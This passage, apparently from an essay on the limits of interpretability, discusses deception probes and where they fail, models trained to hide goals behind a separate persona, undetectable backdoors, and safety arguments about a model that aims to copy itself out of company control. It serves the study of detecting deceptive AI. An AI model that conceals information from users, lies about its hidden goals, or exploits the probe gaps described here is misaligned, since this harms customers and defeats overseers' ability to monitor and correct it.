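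The danger is greatest when researchers choose a direction because it changes the output. A direction computed as the average difference between activations in normal runs, like the one Anthropic used for evaluation awareness, is at least based on differences that occur without intervention.

### Comparing a trained network with a random one

In 2009 researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis tested many brain regions without correcting for chance results, so it reported some that predicted the emotions in the photographs. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its title from this study and argues that interpretability research produces similar false discoveries. For example, it cites work by Heap and colleagues in which sparse autoencoders found apparently interpretable features in transformers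 with random weights.

The paper's remedy is to apply the same method to many random versions of a network. If the method finds an equally good explanation in those, the explanation doesn't show that the trained network learned anything. The test calculates:

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well) ÷ (1 + number of random networks)

If 3 of 100 random networks score at least as well as the trained one, p is 4/101, or about 0.04. Researchers conventionally treat a result with p below 0.05 as unlikely to be due to chance.

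One experiment used probes to tell positive film reviews from negative ones based on the activations of BERT, an older language model. The probes did much better than guessing at every layer, but the experiment could not distinguish the trained model from 100 random versions of it at any layer. For grammatical categories such as noun and verb, it could do so only at the middle layers.

BERT's other layers may still contain the information, since much of it is already in the tokens' embeddings and remains after passing through random layers. The comparison shows how much the trained layers add, which is more relevant to someone who wants to know what a model is computing.

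Comparing against random networks would also have ruled out the complicated maps in Sutter and colleagues' experiments, since those maps worked perfectly on random networks. But this test can only rule out an account that would fit any network. If two accounts both fit the trained network much better than they fit random ones, the test gives no reason to prefer either.

### When the differences matter

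Many differences between accounts are harmless. "The model added 36 and 59" and "the model combined an estimate of 92 with a final digit of 5" are both true of Claude 3.5 Haiku, because they describe the same computation at different levels of detail. Méloux and colleagues deliberately compared accounts at the same level, so the differences they found can't be explained this way. But many of their rival accounts differ only in which neurons hold a value, which may not matter to a company that wants to know what its assistant will do.

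Accounts that agree on every example so far can make different predictions about a new one. The circuits for choosing "him" or "her" in sparse models looked equally good until Drori tried sentences with two names of the same gender. When an account correctly predicts a surprising result, we have some reason to trust it. Gao and colleagues, for example, used their account to predict correctly that the model would make mistakes on long lists. The reason for trust is strongest for cases similar to those the account predicted.

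A disagreement about motive is more serious. Suppose researchers find that a refund assistant represents a delay and leaves it out of its reply. In one account, it is following an instruction to keep replies short. In another, it is trying to avoid a bad rating from the customer. Both accounts fit the activations and the replies so far, but they predict different results from two simple changes:

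| Change | If the motive is brevity | If the motive is the rating |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the instruction to be brief | Mentions the delay | Still omits it |
| Tell the assistant that nobody will rate it | Still omits it | Mentions the delay |

Before running these tests, the company knows enough to tell the customer about the delay, because under both accounts the assistant left it out. The company doesn't know whether deleting the instruction would solve the problem. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends that researchers report all the accounts that still fit, and the company could then rely on what those accounts have in common.

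The tests might not settle the matter, since the assistant could have both motives or might think someone could still rate it. If two accounts made the same predictions under every possible change, an interpretationist would say there was nothing left to disagree about. Real investigations rarely show that two accounts match this completely, because researchers often can't safely create or convincingly fake the situations in which a dangerous motive would make a difference, such as a real opportunity to escape human control.

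## Showing that a model is not thinking something

Premise 6 is that the decoding covers enough of the computation to show what the model is not thinking. A company needs only one accurate reading to discover that its refund assistant is hiding a delay. To rule out that the assistant is hiding one, the company would have to know that the thought is absent from every layer at every token. A model with 100 layers produces 100,000 activations for a conversation of 1,000 tokens, and a tool that reads one layer covers 1,000 of them. Neighbouring layers contain much of the same information, so the tool probably covers more than 1% of what the model represents, but nobody knows how much more.

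The company would also have to consider every form the thought could take. The assistant might represent "hide the delay", or "this customer will complain if I mention the warehouse", or only a general leaning towards good news. A tool that finds one of these could easily miss the others.

### What a run of clean conversations shows

Suppose the assistant has the thought in a fraction p of its conversations, and the company has a tool that never misses it. If the company picks n conversations at random, the chance that all of them are clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

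(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

After 3,000 clean conversations, the upper limit on the thought's true rate is 0.1%, because at any higher rate the company would have had at least a 95% chance of seeing it. But an assistant that handles a million conversations a month could still have the thought in 1,000 of them. To lower the limit to one in a million, the company would need about three million clean conversations. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) makes the same point about rare behaviour in general, that measuring a behaviour with probability p may take on the order of 1/p samples.

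Real tools miss things. If a tool catches only a fraction r of the thoughts, the limit becomes 3/(n × r).

| Share of the thoughts that the tool catches | Upper limit after 3,000 clean conversations | Clean conversations needed for a limit of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.1% | 3,000 |
| 50% | 0.2% | 6,000 |
| 10% | 1% | 30,000 |
| 0% | None | No number is enough |

A tool that misses half of the thoughts at random is therefore not much of a problem, because the company can check twice as many conversations. It is much worse if the tool never catches one kind of thought.

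A tool with a 1% false alarm rate would also flag about 30 of 3,000 honest conversations, and the company would need other evidence to clear each one before calling the sample clean.

The limit also applies only to conversations like those in the sample. If the assistant misleads only customers who mention a lawyer, a sample without such customers will contain no examples of it. Samples from tests have the same weakness when the model can detect the test.

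### How a thought can escape a reading

Every current method leaves part of the activation unexplained. Attribution graphs put this part into error nodes, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' autoencoders leave out 20–40% of the variation. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) measured how much worse a story-writing model with 33 million parameters predicts text without the unexplained part. The researchers replaced the model's activations with reconstructions from a crosscoder, which is like a sparse autoencoder but describes many layers with a single list of features. They then scored the predictions for each layer, with 1 meaning as good as before and 0 meaning as bad as with that layer's MLP switched off. The average score was above 0.9 for the first layer but only 0.13 for the last. The crosscoder had only 1,536 features, so a larger one would presumably do better. The unexplained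 part may be mostly noise, but researchers can't assume that it contains no thoughts.

A tool can also miss a thought because its dictionary has no feature for it, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that these gaps are hard to predict. The rarest concepts are probably the most likely to be missing. If a feature removes one unit of error whenever it is active, a feature for a concept that appears once per 100 tokens reduces the average error by 0.01 units per token. For a concept that appears once per ten million tokens, the reduction is 0.0000001 units, so including it barely lowers the error that training minimizes. We hope that plans to deceive a customer are rare, but that rarity would also make them more likely to be missing from the dictionary.

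Even when the dictionary has the right feature, a different wording may fail to activate it. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) describes a request whose strongest features concerned growing a pathogen. After a small change of wording, they concerned workplace culture, and an auditor who relied on them would have let the request through. For one GPT-2 autoencoder, replacing a single word with a synonym could reduce the average overlap between the top 20 features before and after the change to 0.37, equivalent to sharing about 11 of the 20. When another model rephrased the whole sentence, the overlap could fall to 0.13. Some of this instability comes from GPT-2 itself, since its predicted next word changed in 21% of the single-synonym cases.

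Some information in a model may never take a form that a tool can put into words. For example, Claude tracked line lengths, but the Jacobian lens didn't list any numbers. The lens reads only a small workspace, and most of the variation in activations lies outside it. Nobody has established whether anything as complicated as a plan to deceive can remain entirely outside that workspace.

A thought might also exist only across many steps. Suppose the assistant tells a customer on Monday that the parcel has left the warehouse, on Wednesday that the carrier is slow, and on Friday that the refund period has ended. Every reply could be true, and the assistant might never represent a plan to delay the customer until the refund period ended. It may have learned in training that such replies tend to close cases. An interpretationist might still say it was stalling, but a tool that reads one activation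 at a time would find no plan to stall.

### A probe for deception

Deception probes illustrate these problems in practice, because researchers have tested them on many kinds of lie. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues published the best-known one in 2025, and *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) explains how it works. Researchers give a model a simple statement, such as "The blue whale is the largest mammal on Earth", twice, as though the model had written it. One prompt begins "Pretend you are an honest person", and the other asks the model to pretend to be a deceptive person. The probe learns to tell from the activations which prompt the model received. Researchers leave out the last five tokens of each statement so that the probe can't succeed just by recognising whether the statement is true.

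Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that the probe caught at least 96% of deceptive answers, with a false alarm rate of 1%, in more realistic cases such as a model concealing insider trading. Cooney could reproduce this only by copying an apparent mistake in the released code, which set the alarm threshold using the scores of individual tokens even though the probe classifies an answer by its average score. With the threshold corrected, the probe caught 73.2% of deceptive answers in a set of role-playing examples, down from 96%.

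The probe also raises false alarms on fiction and harmless role-play, so it may partly detect the difference between stating facts and making things up. On one set of lies told under pressure, its AUC was 0.374, below the 0.5 expected from guessing. Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 variants of the probe on Gemma 2 9B and found that the choice of honest and deceptive prompts accounted for 70.6% of the variation in performance. The best single probe raised the average AUC over ten sets of examples only from 0.689 to 0.721. Choosing the best probe for each set raised it to 0.797, but they chose after seeing the results. A company could do something similar only if it knew in advance what kind of deception to look for.

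Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, compared a probe trained on general examples of dishonesty with probes trained on the same kind of lie they were tested on. These are the AUCs for a model with 24 billion parameters, using activations from about two-thirds of the way through:

| What the model lied about | Probe trained on general examples | Probe trained on the same kind of lie |
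|---|---|---|
| Itself, for example whether it is human | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Whether it knows the user's gender | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| The answer to a question about dangerous science | 0.31 | 0.82 |
| Whether it knows how to do something hazardous | 0.13 | 0.95 |

The probes in the last column also had the advantage of reading the activations after a follow-up question about whether the answer was deceptive. Still, the activations clearly contained information about all four kinds of lie. For the last kind, the general probe ranked most pairs backwards and, at its normal threshold, caught almost none of the lies. If a company checked a million conversations with this probe and found nothing, it would still not know whether they contained lies of that kind.

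A probe may miss deception because a model can represent it along more than one direction. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) trained a probe to detect deception, removed the direction it used, and repeated this until no new probe worked. They had to remove about 20 directions in a small Qwen model and nearly 100 in two larger models. One probe may be enough if these directions mostly repeat the same signal, but if they represent different kinds of deception, finding no deception along one direction rules out only one kind.

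### Better probes and a model with two personas

Newer probes are much better. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained probes on 163,016 transcripts of 28 types, including some in which a model lied about its earlier actions. They tested the probes on AI agents instructed to pursue a hidden task alongside an ordinary one. After each step, they asked the agent a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and compared the probe's scores for the answers "Yes" and "No".

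The best probe had an AUC of 0.987 on one set of tasks, compared with 0.977 for the best language model that monitored only the agent's actions. At a 1% false alarm rate, it caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of one large Qwen agent's harmful steps than a language-model monitor did. Performance was still improving when the training data ran out. Reading many tokens and layers together also raised the AUC from 0.89 to 0.98 for one model, Kimi K3, which suggests that some of the evidence in that model is spread across tokens and layers.

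These agents had been instructed to misbehave, which may be easier to detect than misbehavior that comes from a motive of their own. Hollinsworth and colleagues therefore also tested seven of the models that Cooney had trained to hide something. The original 2025 probe had a median accuracy of 52% on Cooney's models, where 50% is chance. The new probes had AUCs above 0.9 on four of the seven and between 0.8 and 0.85 on two more. But the researchers kept only denials that a chain-of-thought monitor had also classified correctly, which probably removed difficult cases. Comparing the model's own scores for "yes" and "no" worked about as well as the probe, so much of this information was available without reading the model's internal computation.

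They trained an eighth model to recommend a fictional cloud company, Bird Labs, to business customers and to deny doing so. The model behaved normally with customers on the free plan. A probe detected 94% of the false denials when business customers asked about the hidden goal, with a false alarm rate of 2%, but it detected only 2% of the denials when customers on the free plan asked.

The probe may have been right both times. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model has a separate persona for free customers, which in some sense believes that it has no hidden goal. If so, an auditor with a free account could run a perfect probe on 3,000 conversations, find that it flagged none of them, and still have no reason to trust the model with a business customer.

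As Amodei warned, any reading, from a probe or another tool, also loses value as evidence if developers train the model against it.

### Turning understanding into a proof

A proof could avoid the limits of sampling because it would cover every possible input. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) applies this approach to small transformers with one layer, one attention head and no MLP. The models read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and had to output the largest. There are 64⁴ inputs, or about 17 million, so a computer can check them all. The 151 trained models were right 99.92% of the time on average.

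The models give each number about 3.4 times as much attention as they would give a number one smaller, then copy what they attend to. For the input 7, 30, 12, 31, the number 31 gets about 77% of the attention and 30 gets nearly all the rest, so the model outputs 31. The researchers used this account to prove a minimum accuracy without running the model on every input. They measured the length of a proof by the number of arithmetic operations it needs.

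| Method | Accuracy the proof guarantees | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Run the model on every input | 99.9% | 140 trillion |
| Check only inputs with at most three different numbers | 95.3% | 34 million |
| Use the full account of how the model works | 70.2% | 2 million |
| Use it without a technique for combining limits | 34.9% | 2 million |

The second method works because the researchers proved that if a model is right on certain simpler inputs, it must also be right on the related inputs with four different numbers. The last two methods save more work by grouping small numbers together and assuming the worst about each group. Understanding the model better makes a shorter proof possible, but the shorter proof gives a weaker guarantee because the researchers have to assume the worst about everything their explanation of the model leaves out.

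These assumptions add up quickly in deeper models. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* gives a formula for how an error limit grows from one layer to the next:

error limit after a layer ≤ K × error limit before it + new error

K is the largest factor by which the layer can stretch the difference between two activations. If K is 2 and each layer adds an error of 0.1, the upper bound on the total error after ten layers is 102.3. The real error might be tiny because many of the errors cancel, but we can't use this in a proof unless someone can explain why they cancel. Gross and colleagues suspect there is often no short explanation.

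Since then, researchers have automated parts of the process, but not for anything like a commercial model. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* describes how to produce a proof from a crosscoder instead of writing one by hand. The resulting guarantee is meaningful within a single MLP layer but useless for the whole model. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) certifies how attention behaves over a range of similar inputs in up to four layers of a synthetic transformer. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) checks claims about individual circuits with automatic solvers, and explicitly doesn't attempt to verify whole language models.

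Ladner and Althoff proved limits on how far an autoencoder's version of GPT-2's activations can differ from the originals when words are replaced with synonyms. They had to treat each layer separately, and the difference grew in later layers until, in their view, the features were arguably no longer meaningful. Retraining one autoencoder reduced the limit by about 90%, but they could still guarantee only that two or three of its top 20 features would remain after the replacements.

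Even a proof for a large model would cover only what people can define precisely. A company could define "never approves a refund above $500" and, in principle, prove that its model meets that definition, but nobody has a definition of "isn't deceiving the customer" that a proof could use.

### Estimates in place of proofs

The Alignment Research Center, which described the problem of the diamond in the vault, is working on a weaker substitute for proof called a heuristic argument. Someone making such an argument presumes that the parts of a computation are independent until there is a reason to think they are related, instead of assuming the worst about how they combine. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) notes that heuristic arguments often give reasonable estimates, although no formal framework for them existed.

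Suppose the refund assistant lies only when three internal conditions hold at once, and each holds in one conversation in 1,000. If the conditions are independent, it lies in at most one conversation in a billion. To show by sampling that the rate is this low, the company would need about three billion conversations without a lie. But if someone discovers that two of the conditions always occur together, the estimate rises a thousandfold, to one in a million. Unlike a valid proof, a heuristic estimate can be overturned by a single discovery like this.

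The Alignment Research Center hopes to estimate the probability of a catastrophic failure without having seen one, as its *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* explains. According to the center's *Competing with sampling*, the explanation behind the estimate could be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible, because an algorithm would use it instead of a person. This approach wouldn't need the part of premise 3 that Hendrycks and Hiscott reject, that there are explanations small enough for a person to understand. But the company would learn only the probability of a precisely defined failure, not what its assistant was thinking.

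The work is at an early stage, and in *Returning to ARC* the executive director of the Alignment Research Center calls the whole programme "an ambitious bet". *Low probability estimation*, a talk about the centre's research, reports that methods using a model's internals beat simple sampling at estimating the chance of rare outputs. The centre's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* describes a method that estimates a network's average output more accurately than sampling does, without running the network. It works on wide networks with random weights, before any training. The centre compares this to the first step of a proof by induction. The next step would be to keep the estimate accurate as training changes the network.

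### Planted behaviour that nobody can find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) considers a client who pays someone else to train a classifier. The trainer adds a backdoor, which is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a secret pattern. In one version, the pattern works like a digital signature. The paper proves that a client who can only send inputs to this model and see its outputs can't find an input that reveals the backdoor in any practical amount of time, unless they can forge signatures.

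Another version holds even if the client has all the weights and the training data. For certain simple kinds of network, no efficient method can tell a model with a backdoor from one without, if a mathematical problem of the kind used in cryptography is as hard as experts believe.

It follows that no efficient tool can find every planted behaviour in every network. This matters to a company that downloads a model from someone it doesn't trust. The result is much weaker evidence about a model that nobody has sabotaged, because the backdoors in the proof were designed to be undetectable and there is no obvious reason ordinary training would produce anything similar. The proof for clients who have the weights also doesn't cover transformers. An ordinary model could still contain thoughts that are hard to find, but this result doesn't show that it does.

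Monitoring a model in use may also be easier than inspecting it in advance, because the monitor has access to the input that triggers the behaviour. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* discusses using an explanation of a model's normal behaviour to flag inputs that the model handles abnormally. If this worked, the company could catch a backdoor the first time someone used it, without having found it beforehand.

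### What a safety argument could claim

Defenders of interpretability can reply that no engineering field proves the absence of faults. Aircraft inspectors, for example, can't show that a wing has no cracks. But they know the smallest crack their instruments reliably detect and how fast cracks grow, so they can schedule the next inspection before a missed crack becomes dangerous.

This is a good answer to anyone who demands certainty. But inspectors can measure how often their instruments miss cracks by testing them on parts known to be cracked, and a crack doesn't change because someone is looking for it. Cooney points out that researchers have no examples of highly capable models with bad goals of their own. They have to train substitutes, and they can test a lie detector on a substitute only if they can show in some other way that the substitute is lying, so the tests favour lies that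 are relatively easy to detect. A capable model might also recognise a test and lie more obviously there than it would in real use.

Cooney sketches how someone could still argue, for example, that "there is less than a 5% probability" that a model believes it has a goal of copying itself out of the company's control. The argument would combine the detector's measured miss rate with assumptions about whether that rate applies to this model. Suppose we start with a 10% chance that the model has the goal, the detector has a 2% false alarm rate, and the detector can't find the goal at all if the test results don't carry over to this model. The table shows the remaining chance that the model has the goal if the detector doesn't flag it.

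| Chance that the test results carry over | Detector catches 90% in tests | Detector catches 100% in tests |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.1% | 0% |
| 80% | 3.1% | 2.2% |
| 50% | 5.9% | 5.4% |

If there is only an even chance that the test results carry over to real use, a detector with a perfect test record still can't support the 5% claim. The company would then gain more from better evidence about how well the tests match real use than from a better detector. Cooney doesn't expect that anyone can currently make such an argument with high confidence.

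The company can make a narrower claim by naming the thought, the setting and the tool. For example, it might say that in conversations like last month's, the assistant told the customer something it internally represented as false less than 0.1% of the time, provided the probe catches nearly all such statements. It could add other kinds of evidence, as in Nanda's portfolio. It can also limit the damage from a missed thought, for instance by having a person review every refusal of a large refund. The company then no longer has to rule out every thought that could lead to a bad refusal.

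A more radical option is to run only the part of the model that researchers understand. If an explanation covered 99.9% of a model, a company could use the explanation in place of the model, and anything in the remaining 0.1% could no longer affect customers. The replacement models behind attribution graphs show that current explanations are far too inaccurate for this. The features the company kept could also have meanings their labels leave out, so it would still have to check that it understood them.
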